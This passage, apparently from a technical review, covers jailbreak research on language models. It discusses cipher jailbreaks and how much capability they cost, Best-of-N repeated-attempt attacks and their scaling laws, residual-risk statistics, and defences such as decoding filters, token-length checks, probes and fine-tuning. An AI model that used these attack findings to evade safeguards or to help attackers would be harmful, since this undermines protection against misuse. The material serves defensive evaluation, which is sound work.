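In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reported the opposite trend in Claude models. They applied their 28 jailbreaks, most of them ciphers, to five sets of science questions, mainly in biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. They compared this with the same model's best score without a jailbreak.

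With a jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, a drop of 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, the setting that lets it reason longest, lost only 7.7%, a drop of 7.1 points. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, average accuracy with one, the absolute loss and, in brackets, the relative loss.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
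|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 25.5 points (39%) | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.1 points (6%) |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 27.1 points (33%) | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.1 points (2%) |
| VCT Text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 15.2 points (32%) | 71.9% → 67.4% | 4.5 points (6%) |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 16.2 points (30%) | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0 points (0%) |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 17.9 points (31%) | 97.0% → 73.2% | 23.8 points (25%) |

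CloningScenarios accounts for two thirds of Opus's total loss. Without it, the average relative loss would be about 3.5%. It is also the only set on which Opus lost more percentage points than Haiku, though Opus still lost a smaller share of its normal accuracy. The scores are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, each worth 3 percentage points, so the exact size of this loss is uncertain.

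Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and accuracy in answers to GPQA Diamond from three of the models. This is expected, since a model that can't read a question can only guess. The correlation could also reflect general ability, though Opus 4.5 reads ciphers better than Haiku 4.5, which fits the decoding explanation.

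This may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from larger models. None of their jailbreaks was a cipher, and several had another model rewrite the prompt. A more capable model may well be able to decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but it can't recover any part of the question lost in rewriting.

The two studies also measured the loss differently. Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but under a jailbreak it answers only 50 and gets 30 of those right. Nikolić and colleagues would compare 80% with 30 out of 50, or 60%, and report a tax of 25%. Zhu and colleagues would compare 80% with 30 out of 100, or 30%, and report a loss of 62.5%. A model that learns to answer more of the questions therefore improves more on Zhu and colleagues' measure.

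Jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more on questions that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each question set required by comparing the models' normal accuracy with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% of its normal level on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. CloningScenarios was an exception, because reasoning added only 17 points there but the average loss was larger, at about 25%. Zhu and colleagues called the pattern suggestive because they had only five question sets, which also differed in length and subject.

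Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's capability when making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They also recommend that risk assessments assume no loss of capability unless someone has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. The evidence supports this advice even though some jailbreaks still reduced capability substantially, because an attacker can choose one that reduces it only slightly. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Zhu and colleagues call the strongest against deployed filters, reduced Opus's accuracy by only about 2%. However, most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters.

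The percentages are less certain. All the models came from one developer, and the questions were harmless substitutes for the requests the jailbreaks were designed to disguise. The questions were also multiple-choice, with answer options in plain text even when the question was in cipher. A model that couldn't read the question could still choose the most plausible option, so the test probably understates the loss. On WMDP Bio, which has four options per question, guessing would score 25%. If only the score above 25% is counted, Haiku's loss is 47% instead of 33%.

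Longer tasks may also be harder to complete under a jailbreak. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that could use tools and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. When the jailbreak was a cipher, the agents were supposed to use it throughout, but they kept reverting to plain text. The test therefore doesn't show how well an agent would do if it stayed in cipher, or what an attacker could achieve by adapting the jailbreaks more carefully.

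## How does the chance of a failure grow with attempts, and what does finding none show?

If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who sends it ten times will almost certainly see ten refusals. Someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A test that finds no failures is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester considers how many attempts an attacker might make.

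### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested how often repeated attempts alone could jailbreak a model. Their method makes small random changes to a request, sends it to the model and tries again with new changes until a judge records a jailbreak or N attempts have failed. It keeps no pool of seeds and does not use the results of previous attempts, so it is simpler than any of the fuzzers described earlier. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each, and read every answer the judge flagged.

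Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of requests when each was sent once without changes, and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none. With random changes to the requests, the attack success rate for Claude was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and all eight systems tested reached at least 50%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on the way the success rate grew with the number of attempts.

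The ASR rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, roughly following a power law:

−ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have succeeded, −ln(ASR@N) is close to the share that haven't, so under the power law each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about the same number. For Claude, a hundredfold increase in attempts raised the ASR from 41% to 78%. This reduced −ln(ASR@N) from 0.89 to 0.25, a factor of 3.6, or 1.9 for each tenfold increase. A power law through these two points gives an ASR of about 62% at 1,000 attempts.

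Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the attack success rate on text after 10,000. The predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and they were consistently too low for the models that ended with high rates.

Most of the useful randomness came from altering the prompts. In a comparison over 500 attempts, altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as unaltered ones, depending on the model. When the models always chose their most probable token, the final attack success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

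### How repeatable is a jailbreak?

Hughes and colleagues also sent each successful prompt another 100 times. On average, a text prompt produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, an image prompt 25% and an audio prompt 15%. For text, the average ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Some of this drop is inevitable because the search stops at its first success. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 altered prompts that each have a 1% chance of working. About ten will work, but each of those ten still has only a 1% chance of working if sent again. The search finds lucky prompts as well as effective ones, and the tester can tell them apart only by sending them again.

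Making the models always choose their most probable token raised the average repeat rate for text only from 29% to 33% across six models. Individual prompts became more predictable, however, as they tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever. Commercial services' outputs vary a little even at this setting, partly because computers round numbers differently.

An attacker may need only one harmful answer, so a low repeat rate offers little protection. It also makes fixes hard to verify. A prompt that works 30% of the time will fail a single retest 70% of the time, even if nobody has fixed anything. A defender needs nine refusals in a row before the chance of seeing them without a fix falls below 5%, and 19 if the prompt works 15% of the time. Testers should therefore record each jailbreak's prompt and how often it works.

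### Why mixed difficulty slows the growth

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. ASR@N is the average of this over all the requests in the test:

ASR@N = average of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Suppose half the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001. The last column shows what would happen if every request had the average p, 0.0505.

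| Attempts per request | Easy half (p = 0.1) | Hard half (p = 0.001) | ASR@N | ASR@N if all had p = 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

With equal difficulty, 100 attempts are enough for almost every request. With mixed difficulty, the easy requests have nearly all succeeded by then, and further growth has to come from the hard ones. (A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 would produce the "hard" column on its own, with no real failures at all.)

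*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to explain the power law. For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, and the Best-of-N data confirmed this. But a benchmark contains requests of many different difficulties. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is then 1 ÷ (N + 1), which gives 1/11 after ten attempts, 1/101 after 100 and 1/1,001 after 1,000. This average follows a power law even though the chance for each request falls exponentially. If more requests have a p close to 0, the average falls more slowly.

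Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears if the number of very hard requests follows a power law near p = 0 and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, because its ASR rose faster than any power law. It complied with every request within the allowed attempts, so the test contained no extremely hard requests to slow the rise in its average ASR.

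Difficulty also seems to depend partly on the request. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Correlations were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a model with an added defence that acts on its internal states.

### Power law, crossover or drift?

In 2026, three research groups proposed different rules for predicting ASR at large N.

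Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, kept the power law. They assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and they estimate its shape from a modest number of attempts at each request. The share of requests still unbroken then falls with a fixed exponent, α:

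1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts already made at each request, and N is the larger number of attempts to predict for. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the share that still haven't succeeded after 1,000 attempts should be 40% × (1/10)^0.3, or about 20%. A smaller α means the success rate grows more slowly, although one passage in the paper wrongly states the opposite.

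They tested the method on HarmBench with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for ASR@N, was off by 12.04 points. It sets p to 0 for any request that hasn't yet succeeded, which amounts to assuming that the request never will. In the worked example above, it would predict an ASR@1,000 of about 55% instead of 82%.

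Feng and colleagues also found that extra attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes had a lower ASR@1 than prompts written by a specially trained model. The random changes overtook those prompts at 15 attempts, which a defender who tested each request only once would have missed. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the model-written prompts.

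Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when they sampled repeated answers to unaltered requests. When they added text generated by an automated attack, the unbroken share for some models fell much faster:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

C, ν and μ are constants. If the attack gives every request at least some minimum chance of success, μ is above 0 and the exponential factor at the end eventually dominates. With a minimum of 1%, for example, fewer than one request in 20,000 would still be unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts. If the hardest requests have a p arbitrarily close to 0, μ is 0 and the power law continues. In their tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct crossed over to exponential growth under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law.

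*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both accounts. In its model, each request has a barrier to success, barrier heights follow a bell curve, and p falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent rises gradually with N. In measurements on small open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

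Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the benchmark. Any finite list has a hardest request, and after enough attempts to break most of the others, that request alone determines the rest of the curve. Similarly, in the worked example, only hard requests with p = 0.001 remain after 1,000 attempts, and the unbroken share falls from 18% at that point to about 0.002% by 10,000. When Biroli measured random subsets of a 400-request benchmark, the crossover came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

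That is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't show that Halder and colleagues' crossover has the same cause. An attack could give every request a minimum chance of success, or it could just raise every p, so that the test reaches its hardest request sooner. Repeating their experiment with much longer lists of requests would help to tell these explanations apart.

Biroli used 100 random variations of each request to predict the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 attempts on two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. But Biroli collected 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000 per request. The 10,000-attempt test needed only a third as many, so the forecast tested the theory without saving any work.

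The practical difference was also small on the 3-billion-parameter model, where both methods did equally well up to about 300 attempts. Their performance differed only once the unbroken share had fallen below 0.1%, which is less than one request out of 400. The main judge was also poor. A human check found that only 14% of the answers it flagged on this model were harmful. Biroli repeated the forecasts with stricter labels and they were still better than the fixed power law's, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on that judge.

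The choice of rule matters more over longer ranges. In this invented example, 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts.

| Rule | Unbroken after 1,000 attempts | Unbroken after 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent of 0.3 | 20% | 10% |
| Exponent that drifts from 0.3 to 0.5 | 20% | 6% |
| Exponent of 0.3 and a minimum p of 0.001 | 8% | Under 0.001% |

A fixed power law tends to underestimate the risk to a defender. Nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve main predictions were too low, as were many of the forecasts in the original Best-of-N work. This suggests that the curve often bends towards faster growth, whichever explanation is right. A forecast over a tenfold range seems reasonable, but a forecast over a hundredfold range should apply several rules and report the result of each.

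None of the three groups tested encodings. The formula for ASR@N would still apply if each attempt used a randomly chosen encoding, as in Huang's string-composition study. In that case, p would be the request's average success rate over all the encodings. The formula would not apply if someone kept sending the same encoded prompt to a model that always chooses its most probable token, because the model would usually give the same answer each time.

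### No failures in 3,000 trials

Testers often find no failures and have to decide whether to stop. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) recalls a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience.

Statistics can at least put a limit on the residual risk, the chance that further testing would reveal a failure not yet seen. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 3,000 trials:

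(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be less than 5%. For any large test that finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the equivalent upper limit on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If p is at the bound of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. To establish that this chance is below 5%, the tester would have to show that p is below about 0.005%, which takes about 58,000 clean trials. In general, meeting that 5% limit takes about 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker might make.

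The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, but a typical safety test repeats the same requests. Suppose a tester picks 300 requests at random and tries each one ten times, 3,000 trials in total. If 1% of all possible requests always succeed and the rest never do, the tester has a 4.9% chance of picking none of the vulnerable ones. The repetitions then add no information, and finding no failures supports a bound of only about 1%, ten times higher than the simple formula gives. Testing more requests would lower the bound more than repeating each one more often.

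The result applies only to failures that the judge can detect and to the system as it was during the test. According to Böhme, statistics can account for random variation, but a change in the system's state invalidates the estimate. For language models, such a change might be a new model version or an added filter, like the one Anthropic applied to the h4rm3l team's account before their final test.

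### Good-Turing and the discovery of species

The rule of three works only while there have been no failures. A tester who has already found several jailbreaks usually wants to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate answers this with a simple ratio:

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of singletons, the kinds of result that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 tests have produced four singletons, the estimated chance that the next test gives a new kind of result is f₁/n = 4/1,000, or 0.4%. This is a natural guess because, if we set aside each test in turn, only the four that produced singletons have a kind of result not found in the other 999.

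Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Ecologists later used it to estimate how many species they had missed. If they keep finding species they have seen only once, many others are probably still undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing by treating each test input as an animal caught in a forest and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

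Böhme tried this with AFL on a library that reads image files, counting each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 singletons, so each input had about a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path, or one expected every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 singletons, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

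AFL's display shows the time since the last new path, which is a much worse guide to how often new paths are still being found. That time was about 18 minutes after 12 hours of fuzzing but 31 seconds after 24 hours, although new paths had become much rarer.

A related formula also uses the number of species seen exactly twice to estimate how many exist in total. After 12 hours, AFL had found an estimated 77.6% of the paths it could ever reach. After a week, Böhme's estimate of the total was lower, and the paths AFL had found in the first 12 hours made up about 91% of it. Early estimates of completeness can therefore be far off, even when the overall trend is right.

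AFL found no crashes during that week. If every crash counts as a new species, the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it finds a new species. This bound is loose because most new paths are harmless. If the tests were independent, the rule of three would give a bound about 150 times lower after 63.6 million inputs. Good-Turing is therefore a poor way to summarize a test that found no failures, and is more useful for deciding whether a search is still finding anything new.

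The Good-Turing estimate can be badly wrong when one test belongs to several species. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program in which a rarely used branch leads to about 1,000 further blocks of code. If the hundredth test is the first to enter that branch, the number of singletons rises from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 1,021 ÷ 100, or about 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

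The same problem would arise if a tester labelled each jailbreak by encoding, harm category and type of answer, and counted each label as a separate species. One unusual jailbreak could then add three singletons. Counting tests instead of labels avoids this.

### The rising cost of new findings

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested the effect of adding computing power by running two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same known bugs in about half the time. But each additional bug found within a fixed time might require doubling the machines again. At that rate, ten more bugs would take about 1,000 times as many machines. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by speeding up the recorded timings and assumed that coordinating them took no computing power, so the real number of machines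 needed would be higher.

Mixed difficulty can explain this too. The easy bugs appear early, and each later one tends to be rarer than the last. Similarly, in the worked example, each tenfold increase in attempts from 10 to 1,000 raises ASR@N by only 20 to 30 percentage points. This helps defenders in one respect, because an attacker with only slightly more resources than the tester should find little that the tester missed. But this holds only if both search in the same way, and an attacker who reuses a published jailbreak can skip almost all of the search.

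### When these estimates fail

Most of these formulas assume that every test comes from the same fixed distribution. A fuzzer that learns from earlier tests breaks this assumption because it mutates promising inputs to make later tests more likely to succeed. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that allow for it.

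Adaptive search can suddenly make an estimate wrong. In one of the *STADS* experiments, AFL had covered 70.5% of a program's statements after ten minutes. Böhme predicted 71.7% for five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3% because AFL had found a way into new code. This doesn't always happen, and most of Böhme's longer forecasts for the same program were within a percentage point of the actual coverage.

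Language-model fuzzers may be more vulnerable to this problem because many of them keep only successful prompts. A search could try 1,000 prompts without success, find one jailbreak and then produce dozens of variants of it within minutes. A failure rate calculated just before the first success would be far too low, and one calculated afterwards would reflect the variants of that jailbreak more than the model's overall behaviour. One remedy is to use an adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample, fixed in advance, to estimate how common they are.

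Attackers may also sample differently. Böhme acknowledges that the guarantee covers only failures within the fuzzer's search space, and only attackers with a similar fuzzer and no more resources. Suppose 3,000 clean trials drew their encodings at random from a list of 200, so that each encoding appeared about 15 times. If an attacker uses only one of those encodings, only its 15 or so trials are relevant, and 15 clean trials are compatible with a success rate of up to 18% per attempt. The trials provide no evidence about encodings that weren't on the list. Testers can show these limits by reporting a bound for each encoding alongside the overall figure.

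The hardest problem is deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Software testers can usually check whether one code fix would remove both failures, and many crashes often have a single cause. The blog Shape of Code (2023) describes how more than 15,000 runs of eight fuzzers on JasPer, an image-processing library, uncovered 77 distinct coding mistakes.

Testers can't trace a language model's jailbreaks to a faulty line of code. Retraining the model to resist one jailbreak may stop many others or none, and researchers have to test again to find out. They therefore have to choose a rule for which jailbreaks count as the same, and they have not agreed on one. If a tester records 12 jailbreaks in 1,000 tests, all with different wording, a rule based on wording counts 12 distinct jailbreaks, but a rule based on encoding counts only one if they all use the same encoding.

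| Two jailbreaks are the same if they share... | Kinds found | Kinds seen once | Good-Turing estimate for the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact prompt | 12 | 12 | 1.2% |
| an encoding and a harm category | 7 | 4 | 0.4% |
| an encoding | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| an underlying weakness | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The strictest rule counts every rewording as a new failure, so a fuzzer that makes small changes to one successful prompt will seem to keep finding them indefinitely. The broadest rule makes it look as if nothing is left to find, but applying it requires judging what caused each failure, which testers can rarely verify. For work on encodings, grouping failures by encoding and harm category is a reasonable compromise, because software can apply it consistently and a defender can see which combinations have failed. It would still count two encodings as separate failures when they exploit the same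 weakness.

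## How do defenders use these findings, and how well do the defences hold?

A defender who learns that a model answers requests in some encoding can decode the text before the model reads it, block text that looks encoded, monitor the model's internal activity, or train the model to refuse. Each approach has worked well in at least one test, usually against encodings that its designers had in mind. Results were much worse in the one study that let an attacker choose among many encodings. Few tests checked how the defences affect people who send encoded text for ordinary reasons.

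### Retokenizing the input

Attacks that change only how the text splits into tokens are the easiest to stop. A service can turn the tokens back into text and split it again in the standard way, so the model never receives the unusual split. A service that accepts only text does this automatically. Geh and colleagues point out that some customers need to submit tokens directly, for example to fine-tune a model, and that nobody can impose this defence on people who run an open model themselves.

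They also argue that retokenizing is a complete solution only if no two tokens stand for the same text, and they count 309,862 such pairs in Llama 3's vocabulary. This seems too pessimistic, because the model still receives the standard split even when retokenizing doesn't preserve which duplicate token the customer chose.

A separate filter also needs protection against text that is split into tokens in unusual ways. When Geh and colleagues tested one open filter on such text, the share of harmful requests it missed rose from 3.3% to 16.2% on one benchmark.

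Retokenizing can also mean breaking up a prompt's tokens at random to try to disrupt an attack. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this on harmful requests followed by gibberish optimized to prevent refusals. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on one model and from 95% to 52% on another, but didn't fall on a third. On the first model, the success rate of harmful requests without gibberish rose from 6% to 11%, and the quality of ordinary answers dropped. Those models are now obsolete, but the higher success rate fits the later finding that safety training is less effective on unusual token splits.

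### Counting characters per token

Encoded text contains few of the common strings in a tokenizer's vocabulary, so it splits into more and shorter tokens than ordinary text. In one example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 in a simple cipher, so the average token shrinks from 4.8 characters to 2.1. The paper's filter flags any text whose average token length falls below a threshold.

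The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With four common tokenizers, it was between 99.1% and 99.8% accurate on every encoding. The service has to tokenize the prompt anyway, so the filter adds negligible computation. It also works on fragments of only about three tokens, so it can scan a long prompt for a short encoded passage.

However, the filter detects encoding, not harm, so it can't distinguish an attacker from a programmer who pastes in encoded data and asks why it won't load. It was also much worse at telling encoded English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic, which also split into short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore added a second tokenizer to recognize such scripts, but they didn't try to detect encoded text written in them. None of their seven prompt collections was devoted to program code, which may well produce more false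 alarms than English prose because it is full of symbols and abbreviations. Low-resource languages in the Latin alphabet probably would too, because tokenizers include few of their words.

### Decoding before filtering

Many filters that miss an encoded request would block it in plain English, so one defence is to decode it first. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast filter that searches each prompt for text in a standard computer encoding, decodes it and labels the result before classifying the prompt. Without this step, encoded requests look much like harmless text to the classifier. The search can't identify attacks by itself, because legitimate prompts contain similar patterns. Even a common English word can look like a short piece of the encoding, which uses ordinary letters and digits.

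In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) added a decoding layer to Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta. The layer handles one standard encoding, one family of simple ciphers and one low-resource language. For the ciphers, it tries every possible key and uses a language detector to find the version that reads as English. They also fine-tuned the filter on examples of all ten kinds of jailbreak in their test, including the three that the layer decodes.

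The share of encoded requests that the filter blocked rose from 2.55% to 98.74% for one scheme, from 4.84% to 84.91% for another and from 32.73% to 76.33% for the third. These gains come from decoding and fine-tuning together, but decoding probably accounts for most of them. Decoding alone raised the share blocked across all ten kinds of jailbreak by 18.6 percentage points. If it affected only the three encoded kinds, their rates rose by about 62 points on average (18.6 ÷ 0.3), compared with 73 points for both together.

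The full system also blocked 1.12% of 2,000 harmless prompts, up from 0.13% for Llama Guard alone. These prompts were all in plain English, however, and every example used for fine-tuning was labelled "unsafe". A filter trained this way could learn to block anything that looks encoded, and a test on plain English wouldn't reveal this. Yang and colleagues left testing harmless encoded prompts and unseen encodings, and measuring the added delay, to future work.

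Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test in their study of eleven encoding attacks on models that accept images. They counted a request as broken if any of the eleven succeeded. Their defence has the target model transcribe any text in an image and restate the request in plain language, and a filter then checks the restatement. A stricter version also checks the still-encoded text and blocks the request if either text looks harmful. The table gives their results for two open filters protecting one model with 7 billion parameters.

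| Defence | WildGuard: requests broken | WildGuard: harmless prompts refused | Llama Guard 3: requests broken | Llama Guard 3: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 89% | 26% | 89% | 26% |
| Filter alone | 77% | 48% | 66% | 29% |
| Decoding, then filter | 68% | 62% | 78% | 33% |
| Filter on text before and after decoding | 43% | 83% | 49% | 36% |

Decoding alone helped one filter a little and made the other worse. Checking both the original and decoded versions helped both filters, but WildGuard then refused most of the harmless prompts. Across five filters and two target models, no combination kept the share of broken requests at 40% or below while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless prompts. Changing the filters' thresholds reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. Adding a defence that paraphrases the input several times and takes a vote reduced the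 share of broken requests to 30%, but the system still refused 84% of harmless prompts.

The refusal rates would be lower in normal use, because the harmless prompts came from a benchmark of questions that sound harmful. The unprotected model already refused a quarter of them. With only 100 harmful requests, each figure for broken requests is uncertain by 8 to 10 points, but neither caveat changes the overall pattern.

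Transcribing images was more clearly worthwhile. Text-only filters blocked none of the harmful requests in images without a transcript, and 67% to 90% with one. Transcription also raised the false positive rate on harmless images by 9 percentage points for one filter and about 70 for two others, so a developer would need to measure this increase for the filter they plan to use.

### Probes on internal states

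A decoding layer works only for encodings that somebody has listed or that its decoder can work out. A probe avoids this problem by relying on the target model's own representation of the text's meaning. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to score how harmful the exchange appears.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. Earlier probes often reacted to a single alarming word, so the new ones require high scores in several stretches of text. Each new probe has about 262,000 parameters, compared with about 90 million for a classifier made by fine-tuning a language model, and uses activations that the monitored model already computes.

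They then tested the probe on five ciphers that the underlying model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, couldn't read. They measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful exchange higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 50%. At first the probe scored about 60%. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached up to 98.85% without retraining, close to the 99.90% it scored on plain text.

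This pattern is useful to defenders because the probe fails when the model can't read the request, which is also when the model is least able to give a harmful answer. The probe improves as the model learns to read an encoding.

However, a model that learned a cipher in pretraining might represent the text differently from one that learned it through fine-tuning. Aziz et al. measured harmfulness inside models and found that harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in English, so a cut-off chosen for English could miss them. A high AUROC also doesn't show how many attacks a probe would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. He et al. report that their probe still does worse on long, legitimate conversations between experts, and that they tested it mostly against attackers who didn't adapt to it.

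A probe can become less accurate if an adaptive attacker searches for inputs that suppress the signal it depends on. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained one probe to predict refusal and another to identify a prompt's topic. Token splits chosen to defeat safety training made the refusal probe less accurate, but harmed the topic probe no more than equally deep random splits did. The model still represented what the request was about, but the signal linked to refusal had weakened. Adding that signal back restored refusals.

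### Training on what a fuzzer finds

Defenders can also use successful jailbreaks as training examples. Goel and colleagues took 1,171 prompts that their template fuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM, had used successfully against Gemma 7B. They paired each prompt with a safe answer to the same request and fine-tuned the model on the pairs.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New run of the fuzzer: attack success rate | 100% | 26% |
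| New run of the fuzzer: average queries per jailbreak | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| Existing templates, any template: attack success rate | 100% | 35% |
| Existing templates, best single template: attack success rate | 75% | 16% |

The first two rows are more informative because the fuzzer was free to write templates that the model hadn't seen. The gain therefore extended to new templates from the same fuzzer, but it is less clear whether it extended further. Both tests used the same requests that supplied the training examples, and neither included encodings or any other kind of attack. Goel and colleagues also didn't report whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests, a common side effect of training on refusals.

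The test on existing templates should have been easy because most of the training prompts combined the same templates with the same requests, so a 35% success rate is high. One round of fine-tuning didn't reliably fix even the failures the fuzzer had already found.

Wolf and colleagues used a more general form of training against unusual token splits, called consistency training. They split each prompt at random and trained the model to behave as it did with the standard split. In three model families, this made the models more resistant to splits chosen by an attacker but somewhat less accurate on ordinary benchmarks. Training after pretraining can evidently close at least part of the safety gap, though Geh and colleagues had suggested that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining.

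Others who train on generated inputs could benefit from Wolf and colleagues' finding that only the prompt should be altered. If a developer also split the answers at random, so that "penguin" appeared half the time as "p" and "enguin" and half the time as "peng" and "uin", even a perfect model could only guess which version came next. Its average error on that word would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. Wolf and colleagues prove this result in general, and they also prove that altering only the prompt leaves the best possible answer unchanged.

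Second, the training prompts have to include harmful ones. After training on only harmless prompts, the attack's success rate on one model fell from 40% to 31.5%, although the internal states for harmful prompts had moved most of the way towards their standard form.

Third, the number of distinct prompts mattered more than the number of versions of each one. Models trained to match their usual outputs were less robust when the training used fewer distinct prompts, and adding more random splits of each prompt didn't make up for it. If the same is true of other attacks, a fuzzer that produces hundreds of variants of one jailbreak is a poor source of training data.

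The training also made models more resistant to typing errors. Protection against gibberish suffixes depended on the training objective, and only one version protected all three models. Ciphers would be harder for this method to handle because a model may misread an encoded prompt, whereas a retokenized prompt contains exactly the same characters as the original. Training a model to answer as if it had understood a prompt it misread could teach it to guess.

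### Filters in deployment

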